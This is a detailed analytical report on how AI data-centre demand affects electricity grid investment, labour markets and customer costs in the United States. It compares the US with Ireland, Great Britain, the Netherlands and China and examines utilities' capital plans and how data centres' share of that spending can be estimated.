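Data centres and grid projects need many of the same electricians, welders and engineers. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the American construction industry needed to attract 349,000 extra workers in 2026. That figure covers all kinds of building, so it is only a rough guide to the shortage of grid workers. A line worker's apprenticeship takes about four years, so workers who started training when the AI boom began are only now qualifying.

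*Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) describes a survey which found that data centres had increased competition for skilled workers and were affecting other developments. Georgia Power is building gas plants in the same labour market. A technology company that loses a lot of money with each month of delay can outbid a utility for workers. If labour made up 40% of a $50 million line replacement and wages rose by 15%, the job would cost $3 million more, and all the utility's customers would pay for it. No large-load tariff charges that increase to data centres.

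### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of their noise, water use, and effects on farmland and electricity bills. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50–60% of the data-centre capacity planned for the next two years will open on time. *Tech companies need more data centers* (KRDO, 2026), an article supplied by a company that moves heavy equipment, says developers have delayed or cancelled nearly half of all planned projects. The two figures are similar, but both reflect local opposition together with other causes, such as shortages of equipment and labour.

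Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns against data centres, tries to isolate the effect of opposition. It counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. A few very large projects can dominate such totals, and a delayed project may still go ahead. No federal agency keeps a count.

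Local governments can also pause new projects, as St. Charles, Missouri, did in August 2025 with a one-year moratorium. Thompson (2026), a recruiter for the construction industry, writes in the opinion article *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support* that even Texas has taken steps to slow development.

A local refusal doesn't always reduce demand on the grid. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer switched to a design that needed little water and continued under the county's rules. State regulators approved its electricity contract in December, and the local utility still had to plan for the data centre. If a developer moves to another state, the first utility may be left with plans for a power line it no longer needs.

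Opposition could also make technology companies pay more towards the grid. Building Design+Construction's *Are data centers barreling toward a growth wall?* (2026) reports that developers are trying to win over residents by responding to their concerns. A new substation that also improves the town's supply would persuade residents more than a public-relations campaign.

### If AI spending slows

By January 2026, investors were already asking whether data centres were a bubble. *Utilities 2026 Outlook* (Bischof and Miller, 2026), a report published that month by the investment research firm Morningstar, made the question its first theme. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election gains would slow data-centre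 construction.

What a slowdown would do to a grid project depends on how far the project has got.

| Stage | What happens if the data centre drops out |
|---|---|
| In a forecast only | The utility removes it and loses little |
| Equipment reserved | The utility uses it elsewhere, sells its place in the queue or loses its deposit |
| Under construction | The utility finishes it for other customers or cancels it, and somebody pays for the work already done |
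| Finished | Other customers may use it, while exit fees cover part of the remaining cost |

A delay would also be expensive. If a $3 billion plant were finished a year before its customer arrived, investors would need $225 million to earn a 7.5% return for that year. The customer's minimum payments would cover much of this if the contract had started and the customer could still pay. A heavily indebted developer is less certain to be able to pay than Microsoft or Google.

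A slump could also make renewal harder to finance. If investors expected less growth and sold utility shares, a utility whose share price fell by 20% would have to issue 25% more shares to raise the same $820 million. But cancelled data centres would free turbines, transformers and workers for other projects, so utilities could replace old equipment sooner and perhaps more cheaply, if regulators still let them raise the money.

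By early December there was little public sign that utilities or technology companies had cut their plans because of the fall in shares. Entergy's request to build seven more plants for Meta was still due for a vote on 16 December. *GE Vernova* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, reports that the turbine maker raised its targets on 28 October after quarterly orders nearly doubled to $29.3 billion, but that was a week before the worst day for shares. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that turbine orders had already slowed somewhat. This is weak evidence that customers have changed their plans, because GE Vernova has sold most of its slots until 2031 and would take fewer orders even if demand held up.

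Reservations should give an earlier warning than completed plants because customers can cancel them more cheaply. Siemens Energy says its reservations usually become firm orders within six to 12 months. The large technology companies next report their spending plans in late January and early February 2027, and many utilities update theirs in February.

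## What other countries have done

Like American utilities, Ireland, Great Britain and the Netherlands have mostly strengthened their grids after customers asked for power. Customers in all three have faced long waits. China built much of its long-distance network before AI data centres needed it.

### Ireland

Irish data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. They drew about 875 MW on average that year and accounted for 77% of the growth in Irish electricity use over the decade. Most of this growth came from ordinary cloud computing, since data centres' use had already quadrupled by 2022. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports a projection, given to a parliamentary committee, that data centres will account for about 35% of demand by 2035.

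Nearly all of these data centres are around Dublin, where the network ran out of capacity. The state-owned grid operator, EirGrid, built a large substation at Castlebaggot, west of the city. Its capacity was "exhausted by data centres before it was completed", according to EirGrid documents seen by RTÉ. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told network companies to connect a data centre only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU had rejected a formal ban, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the result as a de facto moratorium. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reports that EirGrid began telling operators to expect no new connections in the Dublin area until at least 2028.

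Demand kept rising because companies still had contracts from earlier years. Data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, although yearly growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025.

Some developers turned to the gas network instead. By June 2025, 11 data centres had contracts for gas connections with a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW, and 15 more applicants would have raised the total to about 7,400 MW, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). Many wanted gas only for backup generators. Because of the risk to supply, the CRU has since proposed making gas connections for new industrial customers interruptible until the network is reinforced.

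The restrictions did not lead to enough power plants either. RTÉ's *EirGrid says power grid facing 'challenging situation' from 2026 to 2028* reports that EirGrid blamed the situation on delays to new generation as well as rising demand, and was relying on temporary emergency generators and the old Moneypoint plant for backup.

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 rules with a policy that makes new data centres bring their own supply. The law firm Matheson summarises the main terms in *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). A data centre with a connection of 10 MVA or more (roughly 10 MW) must provide new generation or storage, on site or electrically close by, that can reliably supply the full capacity of its connection. The plant must sell its electricity into the wholesale market, so other customers can use it, unlike the nearby plants in SPP that may serve only their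 data centre. Within six years of connecting, the data centre must also match at least 80% of its yearly use with additional Irish renewable electricity.

Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs at 82% of its maximum load on average. It would need about 575 GWh of new renewable electricity a year, the output of a 235 MW wind farm running at 28% of its maximum on average. If EirGrid counted the wind farm at 10% of its maximum output, the farm would cover about 23 MW of the data centre's 100 MW capacity requirement. The data centre's owner would have to find the other 77 MW, probably from gas or batteries.

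The trade group Digital Infrastructure Ireland objected that an on-site power plant can double the cost of building a data centre, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). That looks too high for a gas plant. At BNP Paribas's American estimate of $3,000 per kW, a 100 MW plant would cost $300 million, while a data centre of that size often costs around $1 billion before chips. The plants will be harder to finance than ordinary ones because the CRU will let them bid only for one-year capacity contracts, as Matheson notes, while other new plants can get ten-year contracts. Developers will therefore have to rely on the data centre's own contract to reassure lenders.

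It is too early to judge how much construction the policy will lead to. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026), published in May, allows 7.5 to 18 months to make a connection offer, so a developer that applied then would normally wait until at least January 2027. EirGrid also warned applicants that a pending court challenge could change the rules.

In Ireland, a data centre that brings its own power plant doesn't solve the shortage of power lines. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026) reports that EirGrid considers Greater Dublin fully constrained and sees room for perhaps 150–300 MW around Galway, Limerick and Cork, or more where renewable plants connect at the same point. Many suitable substations are scheduled for refurbishment, and new connections there are unlikely before the mid-2030s. UCC's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint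 Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a market survey that put potential new data-centre capacity at 5.8 GW, close to Ireland's peak demand.

Ireland's regulator, the CRU, approved a baseline of €13.8 billion for the electricity network for 2026–2030, of which €10 billion is capital spending. It will allow up to €18.9 billion if the network companies deliver quickly. The plan includes 29 major transmission projects and 80,000 replacement poles. The CRU justifies the spending by citing new homes, electric cars, heat pumps, offshore wind, storm damage and industry's growing demand. It does not name data centres, but they must account for some of the need, given their share of demand growth. The poles would need replacing even without them.

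The CRU expects the programme to add €12–21 a year to the average customer's network charges. There is disagreement over whether data centres pay enough towards it. The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) covers a report suggesting that consumers pay disproportionately more than large data centres. According to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*, the CRU's chair, Fergal Mulligan, denied that customers bear a "disproportionate brunt", but the CRU has begun reviewing network charges.

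### Great Britain

Great Britain's connection queue filled up with power plants before data centres became a large part of it. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, used to offer connections in the order developers applied, and the queue grew to more than 700 GW of generation and storage. In April 2025 the regulator, Ofgem, approved rules that let a power project keep its place only if it is ready to build and fits the government's plan for clean power. In December 2025 NESO gave priority to about 283 GW of projects.

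The reform did less to sort requests from large customers, who had to show they were ready but did not have to fit within a national total. Requests to draw power from the grid rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. In early 2026 Ofgem counted about 140 data-centre projects that wanted a total of around 50 GW, more than Britain's peak demand of about 45 GW. Data centres currently use roughly 2.5% of the country's electricity, so many of those projects are probably speculative. Ofgem began consulting on tougher tests for them.

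The government is also trying to steer data centres to particular places. It announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025, offering faster planning decisions and help with grid connections at sites that could secure at least 500 MW. By January 2026 it had named five. In November 2025 it proposed to cut electricity prices in some of the zones from April 2027, by up to £24 per MWh in Scotland and £14 in north-east England. A 500 MW data centre in Scotland with an 82% load factor would save about £86 million a year.

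The discount is larger in Scotland because grid operators often pay wind farms there to switch off when the lines to England are full. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use some of the power these farms would otherwise not generate, and may reduce the need for another line. But it also runs on calm days, when it draws on the same limited supply as everyone else.

Wind power and electrification explain most of Britain's planned transmission spending. In July 2022 the system operator published a £54 billion plan to help connect up to 50 GW of offshore wind by 2030, and that December Ofgem put 26 large projects, worth about £20 billion, on a faster approval track. Planners had already done the work behind these decisions when ChatGPT was released in late November 2022. A second plan, in March 2024, added £58 billion, mainly to connect another 21 GW of offshore wind. Several of the largest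 projects are undersea cables that carry Scottish power south.

Data centres affect the grid more in some places than in others. In 2022 developers in parts of west London learned that new housing might have to wait until the mid-2030s for power, partly because data centres had reserved so much capacity. National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, has since planned a substation nearby at Uxbridge Moor to serve more than a dozen data centres. A large customer pays for equipment that only it uses, while all customers share most of the cost of reinforcing the wider transmission network.

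### The Netherlands

The Dutch grid is so congested that network companies have turned away factories, shops and schools as well as data centres. In June 2022 the state-owned transmission operator, TenneT, stopped accepting new large customers in the southern provinces of North Brabant and Limburg, and similar limits later spread across most of the country. By 2025 roughly 12,000 businesses were waiting to draw more power, and thousands of others were waiting to feed power in.

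Data centres, which used 3.3% of Dutch electricity in 2021, were only one cause. Solar farms had spread quickly in rural areas with weak networks, and companies and households were replacing gas with electricity. A developer could build a solar farm in a year or two, but TenneT often needed eight to ten years to build a new high-voltage line and its substations.

Customers were willing to pay, but the network companies built too late. Regulation had encouraged them to avoid spending on capacity that might go unused, and they generally waited for firm requests before expanding. When the requests came, they were short of technicians, land and permits. They now invest about €8 billion a year, and a government review in 2025 estimated that €195 billion would be needed in total by 2040. Many of the grid upgrades will not be finished until the 2030s.

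The Dutch government and local councils responded to data centres mainly by limiting them. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new ones for a year in 2019. In 2022 the national government restricted the largest sites to two areas in the north, and Meta dropped plans for a very large data centre at Zeewolde after political opposition. Land use and the landscape were as much an issue as electricity.

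Dutch network companies have also started to use existing lines more fully. Under one type of contract, TenneT guarantees a customer access for at least 85% of the hours in a year and can refuse to supply power in the rest. TenneT estimated that such contracts could make about 9 GW available outside peak hours. The contracts suit battery owners better than most data centres, which would have to run on backup power for up to 1,314 hours a year. That is about 15 times as many hours as in the mildest case of the Duke study.

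### China

China's central government plans the main power lines, and two state-owned companies build nearly all of them. The larger, State Grid, plans to invest 4 trillion yuan (about $570 billion) in 2026–2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. That is about $114 billion a year, not far above the $103.5 billion that American investor-owned utilities expected to spend on transmission and distribution in 2025. China builds far more new long-distance lines than the United States, and the difference in spending is much too small to explain this. Construction is cheaper in China, while American utilities spend more of their money on local networks and usually need several states' approval for long lines.

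China's State Grid opened its first 1,000 kV line in 2009. By 2025 the country had about 40 lines that ran either at 1,000 kV or on direct current at 800 kV or more. Direct current loses less power over long distances. The government wanted the lines to carry hydroelectric, coal, wind and solar power from the west to the cities in the east. Data centres used about 100 TWh in 2024, or 1% of China's electricity. The country's total use rose by around 500 TWh in 2025, twice what all American data centres used that year.

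In February 2022 the Chinese government launched the East Data, West Computing programme, which moves some of the data centres' electricity demand closer to the power plants. It designated eight regional hubs, including Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. Fibre-optic cables connect the hubs to users in the east. The distance matters little for storing data or training AI models, but services that need a very fast response must be near their users. The government wanted the hubs to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

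Planning ahead has also produced waste. In mid-2024 customers were using only about 63% of the server racks in the hubs. In 2016 Gansu's wind farms lost 43% of their potential output, partly because developers built them faster than State Grid could build lines. An 8 GW line from Gansu to Hunan opened the following year, but for several years it could carry only about half its rated power because the networks at each end were not strong enough. Chinese customers pay for such mistakes through regulated network charges, and state-owned companies can accept low returns while they wait for demand. Local governments have also subsidised electricity for data centres in the west, which partly explains the low price there.

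### Building before or after the demand

| Country | Data centres' share of electricity | Who plans the main lines | Who pays for the shared network | When capacity arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 23% (2025) | EirGrid, with spending limits set by the CRU | All customers; new data centres must also bring supply | After the demand around Dublin |
| Great Britain | about 2.5% | NESO, the government and Ofgem | All customers, apart from equipment for one site | After wind farms and large customers had queued |
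| Netherlands | 3.3% (2021) | TenneT, under a national regulator | Customers who draw power | Years after the demand |
| China | about 1% (2024) | Central government and state companies | All customers, with state companies accepting low returns | Often before AI demand |

Building early is much less risky where demand is growing fast. Suppose a network can carry 20% more electricity than its customers use. If demand grew by about 5% a year, as it has recently in China, customers would use up the spare capacity in less than four years. Total Irish electricity use grew by about 3% a year between 2015 and 2025, which would use it up in about six years. Excluding data centres, Irish use grew by only 0.8% a year, which would take 23 years. Data centres therefore gave Ireland a reason to build ahead, but the network companies would have had to act before 2021, while much of the demand was still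 a forecast.

Public ownership alone doesn't lead to early building, since EirGrid and TenneT are both state-owned. Regulators must also let network companies charge customers for capacity that may go unused for some years. At the earlier rates, a $1 billion line finished five years too soon would cost customers about $480 million before anyone needed it. China's government can impose that cost without a contested rate case. In Ireland, the CRU has called for a "State-led approach" to data centres, with development targets and infrastructure planned in advance. The Irish government's January 2026 action plan proposes "green energy parks" that would put very large users beside renewable plants, mostly from 2030.

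## Testing whether data centres caused the investment

American utilities now publish record spending plans and often name data centres as a reason. Whether data centres have brought about additional investment depends on four questions:

1. Did companies plan to spend more?
2. Did they spend it?
3. Did they finish more plants and lines?
4. Would they have built the same things anyway, and as soon?

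The answer to the first is clearly yes. The evidence gets thinner from there.

### What utilities plan to spend

Investor-owned utilities plan to spend at least $1.4 trillion between 2026 and 2030, up from $1.1 trillion in the previous year's five-year plans, according to PowerLines (2026), a consumer group that reviewed the investor calls and filings of 51 companies. PowerLines calls this an increase of more than 21%, while Fortune's *US utility spending jumps to $1.4 trillion amid AI construction boom* (2026) says more than 27%. Rounding probably explains the difference. PowerLines also says the ten largest plans, worth $707 billion, make up almost 53% of the total, which puts the total nearer $1.34 trillion. However, 14 of the companies published plans shorter than five years, so the full five-year figure is higher.

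Lehmann, Lowrey and Doerr (2026), analysts at S&P Global, forecast a similar total of $1.295 trillion for 46 companies. Four months earlier, their group had forecast $1.169 trillion for the same years.

These totals cover everything a holding company builds or buys, including gas pipes, offices and software. They leave out city-owned utilities, cooperatives and many independent power companies. They are also not approved budgets. Over the past five years, regulators granted 64% of the money utilities requested in rate increases, up from 52% over the previous 20 years.

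A utility's five-year spending total can rise even if it hasn't added any projects. Suppose it plans to spend $10 billion in the first year and $1 billion more each year after that, for a total of $60 billion. A year later, the $10 billion year drops out and a $15 billion year comes in, so the total rises 8% to $65 billion. Nationally, the earlier plans started at about $208 billion a year and totalled $1.1 trillion, which implies growth of roughly 3% a year. Moving the window forward would therefore explain only about three percentage points of the 21% increase.

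AEP, which owns utilities in 11 states, has raised its capital plans further than most. S&P Global (2022) reported AEP's plan of October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. The next two plans are in T&D World's *AEP bumps five-year capital plan by 25%*, and the two after that are in AEP's *2026-2030 Investment Growth* and its 2026 update. AEP announced its latest plan on 28 October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *AEP Announces $100 Bln Five-Year Capital Plan* (2026).

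| Years covered | Total | Distribution | Transmission | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2027 | $40 billion | about $11 billion | $15 billion | at least $8.6 billion |
| 2024–2028 | $43 billion | $11.3 billion | $16.0 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2025–2029 | $54 billion | $13.4 billion | $20.6 billion | $14.3 billion |
| 2026–2030 | $72 billion | $17 billion | $30 billion | $21 billion |
| 2026–2030, revised | $78 billion | $17 billion | $33 billion | $24 billion |
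| 2027–2031 | $100 billion | – | – | – |

The last increase in AEP's investment plan, of about 30%, came as contracted large loads jumped to 84 GW (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). A single 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio accounted for most of the jump.

AEP has a financial incentive to announce a large plan. The $78 billion version would raise its rate base from $80 billion in 2025 to $134 billion in 2030. If shareholders financed half of the extra $54 billion and earned the average allowed return of 9.73%, their yearly profit would rise by about $2.6 billion. Investors can bid up the shares years before the plants and lines exist. AEP's *A Powerful Investment*, a page for shareholders, presents the $100 billion plan alongside a long-term growth rate of 9–11%.

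Other large utilities have also raised their plans. Argus Media's *US utilities boost capex plans to records on AI demand* (2026) lists plans of $103 billion at Duke, $81 billion at Southern and $65 billion at Dominion. In November, Xcel announced a $70 billion plan focused on renewables, up from $60 billion, according to Utility Dive's *Exelon eyes $8B in storage* (2026). Duke kept its plan at $103 billion. Penrod (2026) reports in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* that Duke's list of prospective large customers had hardly changed since the first quarter, at 15.4 GW.

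### What they have spent

Actual spending has risen too. Investor-owned utilities spent $765 billion in the five years to 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Power Boom to Drive $1.1 Trillion in US Utility Grid Spending* (2025). They spent $178.2 billion of that in 2024 (T&D World's *U.S. Electric Companies Projected to Invest More Than $1.1 Trillion* (2025)). Lehmann and colleagues put 2025 spending by a slightly different group of companies at roughly $200 billion, close to the $208 billion the industry had projected.

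PowerLines found that, over ten years, utilities have spent an average of about 95% of what they projected. But it compared each year's spending with the latest projection for that same year. The industry published its 2025 projection in October, when the year was three-quarters over, so coming close to it was not difficult. Utilities could still fall well short of a five-year plan.

Much of the increase is also still to come. Lehmann and colleagues forecast spending of $259 billion in 2026, 29% more than in 2025, and about $276 billion in each of the two years after that. *US electric utilities step up spending to power energy boom* (Matta and Sadh, 2026) gives analysts' forecasts for individual companies, which can be used to calculate how much each must spend later to complete its plan.

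| Company | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Yearly average needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP ($78 billion plan) | $8.4 billion | $12.5 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Duke | $14.1 billion | $17.2 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Southern | $12.8 billion | $15.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Entergy (plan to 2029) | $7.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $10.7 billion |

AEP's new $100 billion plan requires an average of $20 billion a year. To meet it, AEP would have to spend almost twice as much each year from 2027 to 2030 as it did in 2025. Entergy already has plants under construction, and its spending could peak sooner. The analysts may define spending a little differently from the companies, so these figures are approximate. Full accounts for 2026 will not be available until early 2027.

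### What companies have built

US developers completed 53 GW of power plants and batteries in 2025, the most in any year since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. That included 27.2 GW of solar farms and 15 GW of batteries.

Developers still completed only about 83% of the capacity they had expected to add that year. With more than four months left, they had expected to complete 64 GW, according to EIA's *developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). Solar additions fell from their 2024 record, and PV Tech's *EIA* attributes much of the slowdown to federal policy.

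The 2025 total was also only slightly higher than in 2024. Power Magazine gives industry figures of 52 GW for 2024, including 32.5 GW of solar. It attributes all of this to investor-owned utilities, but the EIA counted only 30.8 GW of new solar farms in the whole country that year, so the 52 GW must include other companies' plants.

Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026: 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind, 6.3 GW of gas and a little from other sources. The trade group SEIA reports in *6 Records Solar and Storage Have Crushed* (2026) that solar and batteries made up 91% of new capacity in the first quarter. EIA (2026) reports that operators added 8.3 GW of batteries in the first half of the year and expected to add another 14 GW in the second. They would need that faster pace to come close to the planned 24 GW. If developers completed 83% of the 86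 GW, the total would be about 71 GW, still a record.

Little of this is what utilities are planning for data centres. Georgia Power, Entergy and Duke are relying heavily on gas plants, most of which will open later in the decade. The EIA's total also includes plants owned by independent companies whose spending isn't counted in the $1.4 trillion, so dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless.

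Plans for some of the new capacity predate the AI boom. SunZia, a wind farm in New Mexico, and two offshore wind farms in New England account for about 5.2 GW, or 44%, of the wind power due in 2026. Developers had planned all three before ChatGPT appeared.

The record for transmission is weaker. EIA's *Grid infrastructure investments drive increase in utility spending over last two decades* (2024) used utilities' financial filings with FERC and found that yearly transmission spending nearly tripled after inflation between 2003 and 2023, to $27.7 billion. Yet developers completed far fewer miles of large line in 2024 than in 2013. Much of the extra money in 2023 went on substation equipment and poles. Utilities and transmission companies plan to spend $138 billion in 2026–2028, about double the earlier yearly rate, but most of the large lines approved since 2023 won't open until the 2030s.

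### Inflation, storms and old equipment

A utility that pays more for the same equipment records more investment without adding any more to the grid. Utilities spent 23% more in 2023 than in 2022 on the transformers that serve homes and businesses, which the EIA blamed on supply-chain and manufacturing problems. In 2026, manufacturers told the Department of Energy that supply chains for many products were "approaching a breaking point", according to Utility Dive.

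The industry's figures for 2020 and 2025 show where spending rose fastest. The last column removes consumer-price inflation of about 25%.

| Spending by investor-owned utilities | 2020 | 2025 projection | Increase | Increase after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $34 billion | $62 billion | 86% | 49% |
| Gas networks | $24 billion | $29 billion | 22% | −2% |
| Transmission, distribution and other | $82 billion | $116 billion | 41% | 13% |

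Grid equipment has risen in price faster than consumer goods, so real investment in wires probably grew by less than 13%, and may have barely grown at all. Generation accounts for 42% of the total increase before adjusting for inflation. Data centres explain some of that, but in 2023 most of the growth in utilities' spending on power plants came from Georgia Power's Vogtle reactors, which the company had started long before that year. S&P Global (2025) also points to state rules that require more renewable energy.

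Utilities give several reasons for their current plans. PowerLines found that 32 of the 51 companies cited data centres and growing demand, 28 cited resilience and extreme weather, and 16 cited ageing equipment. Many gave more than one reason, and these counts don't measure how much money is being spent for each. FirstEnergy, which plans to spend $36.2 billion, described its plan as entirely about reliability and resilience. Southern California Edison is putting 22% of its distribution investment into replacing old equipment. Entergy's Louisiana utility has a separate ten-year, $5 billion plan to protect its network from storms.

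Companies may give different audiences different reasons for the same investment. PowerLines notes that a utility may present a project to investors as growth and later justify it to its regulator as a reliability measure. *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 election, in which electricity prices were a prominent issue, executives who had been promoting their data-centre pipelines began to stress how varied their sources of growth were. The projects had not necessarily changed. Stated reasons are therefore a poor basis for attributing investment to data centres or to other causes.

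### How much is due to data centres?

The cost of serving the expected demand gives a better but still rough estimate. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centres add about 57 GW of peak demand between 2025 and 2030, while utilities' forecasts include about 90 GW. Power plants cost about $2.9 billion per gigawatt of data-centre demand in NIPSCO's plan for Amazon, and new high-voltage lines cost about $0.67 billion per gigawatt in PJM's 2023 plan.

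Regulated utilities would build the lines for nearly all of this demand, but independent companies would build many of the power plants. The table is based on the assumption that utilities would build the plants for half of this demand.

| | 57 GW of new demand | 90 GW of new demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lines for all of it | $38 billion | $60 billion |
| Plants for half of it | $83 billion | $131 billion |
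| Total | $121 billion | $191 billion |
| Share of $1.34 trillion | 9% | 14% |

Data centres account for a larger share of the increase in spending. If costs rise by 25% between the midpoints of 2020–2024 and 2026–2030, repeating the earlier period's $765 billion of work would cost $956 billion. The real increase would be about $384 billion, and data centres would account for 32–50% of it. If costs rise by 40%, the real increase would fall to $269 billion and data centres' share would rise to 45–71%.

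Data centres probably account for around a tenth of what utilities plan to spend, and between a third and two-thirds of the real growth in that spending. The estimate could be too low because utilities will also spend before 2031 on power plants and lines for data centres that open later. It could be too high if many data centres use spare capacity, accept interruptions to their power supply or build private power plants.

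AEP's contracts could also make the estimate wrong. The company says that signed financial commitments support all of the 84 GW it expects to add by the end of 2031, which is nearly as much as the 90 GW in all utilities' forecasts for 2030. Utility Dive (2025) reports that AEP's peak demand, adjusted for weather, rose by 4.1 GW in the year to mid-2025, to 37.6 GW, largely because of data centres and other industrial customers. AEP would need to connect about 16 GW a year, four times as much, to add the full 84 GW on time. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Argus Media that the more projects ask to connect, "the more skeptical we have to be about them being realized".

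Not all of the $121–191 billion would be additional investment, either. Some of it, such as part of Entergy Louisiana's spending on plants for Meta, may only bring forward plants that the utility would have built in the 2040s.

### Places with many and few data centres

If data centres were the main cause, spending should have risen most where they are most common, and at first sight it has. Utilities in the South plan to spend $572 billion, nearly half of the national total, compared with $272 billion in the Midwest, $225 billion in the West and $195 billion in the Northeast. A director of PowerLines called the Southeast "a particular hot spot", according to Utility Dive.

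But the South also has the most people. Planned spending is about $4,300 per person in the South and $3,400 in the Northeast, using census regions. Southern utilities often own power plants, while most in the Northeast do not. If generation made up 30% of planned spending in the South, as it does nationally among companies that publish a breakdown, the rest would come to about $3,000 per person. That is less than in the Northeast, where data centres have had much less influence. Southern utilities also have to protect their lines from hurricanes.

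Comparing how much individual companies raised their plans removes some of these differences, because a utility's size and climate change little in a year.

| Company | Previous plan | 2026–2030 plan | Increase | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | $54 billion | $72 billion | 33% | New large loads |
| FirstEnergy | $28.2 billion | $36.2 billion | 28% | Reliability and resilience |
| Eversource (New England) | $24.2 billion | $27.8 billion | 15% | Ageing equipment and safety |

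If AEP's plan had grown as fast as Eversource's, it would have reached about $62 billion. New large loads could then explain the remaining $10 billion, which is more than half of the increase. If the plan had grown as fast as FirstEnergy's, only about $3 billion would be left to explain. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* reports that data centres, including cryptocurrency sites, make up 88% of the new demand AEP expects.

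Neither company is an ideal match for AEP. Eversource owns few power plants, so it would not have built more even if its demand had grown. FirstEnergy operates in PJM, where data centres on the same network may make some of its "reliability" work necessary. A comparison of two utilities therefore has to account for what each is responsible for building. The choice of comparison can change the share of the increase attributed to data centres from a sixth to more than half.

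### What a proper test would need

Meeks, Pless and colleagues found that utilities invested more after data centres arrived. Their study uses 15 years of data from many utilities, so it tests causation better than a comparison of three companies does. But the data end in 2024, before most of the spending now under discussion. Data-centre companies also choose where to build, and may favour utilities that were already expanding. Researchers could reduce that problem by using the highway plans that Watten and colleagues used to study prices.

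Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, which allows another test. Suppose a company shortlists three sites, each served by a different utility, and builds at one. The other two utilities are a useful comparison because the developer also considered their networks good enough. A researcher could track grid spending at all three for ten years before and after the decision. If spending moved together before the decision and then rose only at the chosen utility, the data centre would be the likely cause. But utilities rarely publish applicants' names, and a data centre can also raise costs for other utilities in the same region.

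Project records would help most. PJM already publishes the reasons for local transmission work. In May 2026, for example, AEP reported that a customer near Botetourt, Virginia, wanted 10 MW by the end of 2027 and 300 MW by the end of 2031, and PJM (2026) listed "customer service" as the driver. To add up the effect of data centres, researchers would also need to know:

- whether the customer is a data centre
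- what the utility spent and when the equipment entered service
- when the utility would have needed the same work without that customer

The last item is the hardest to obtain, because utilities have no reason to calculate it unless a regulator asks. Georgia, Louisiana and Virginia could require it whenever a utility applies to build a power plant or power line. Regulators often lack even basic information. PowerLines found that few states require full plans for local distribution networks, and that utilities don't always give their regulators the five-year plans they show to investors.

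### Have the neglected parts of the grid gained?

Capital spending on local distribution networks was rising well before the AI boom. It grew by 160% after inflation between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, according to the EIA. Spending on overhead lines, poles and towers more than tripled. Utilities were replacing old equipment, preparing for severe weather and connecting new customers.

AEP's plans suggest that data centres have added little to spending on local distribution. Between the plan of October 2022 and the revised one of early 2026, planned generation spending nearly tripled, transmission spending more than doubled and distribution spending rose by about 55%, before adjusting for inflation. Distribution's share of the plan fell from about 28% to 22%, although AEP did not cut local work to make room for data centres. When AEP added $6 billion in early 2026, it put all of it into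 transmission and an Indiana utility's gas generation, and left distribution at $17 billion.

Georgia is the clearest case so far of a promised surplus from data centres' payments. The money is meant to reduce household bills, which may be the better choice for customers who are struggling to pay, but it doesn't fund the replacement of grid equipment such as poles.

Links between regions have gained even less, because the large plans grid operators have approved since 2023 mainly reinforce their own networks. The planned lines will do little to bring in power from another region during a local shortage or heatwave.

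Reliability has not clearly improved either. American customers lost power for about 11 hours on average in 2024, roughly twice the average of the previous decade, mainly because of hurricanes. Excluding major storms and similar events, the average has stayed near two hours a year. The chief executive of PPL, the Pennsylvania utility, told investors that the industry's performance was getting worse because storms were becoming more frequent and severe. Outages might have been longer without the new spending. But most outages start on local distribution lines, whereas the largest data centres connect to the transmission system, so a new 765 kV line will seldom prevent an outage when a tree falls on a local line.

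Reliability also depends on having enough power plants, and data centres have so far made this harder in PJM, which is already short of capacity. The plants that utilities and independent companies are now planning could reverse this if they open before the demand arrives. Regulators could measure the effect on local reliability by using utilities' existing records to compare outages in towns near new data-centre substations with outages in similar towns elsewhere.
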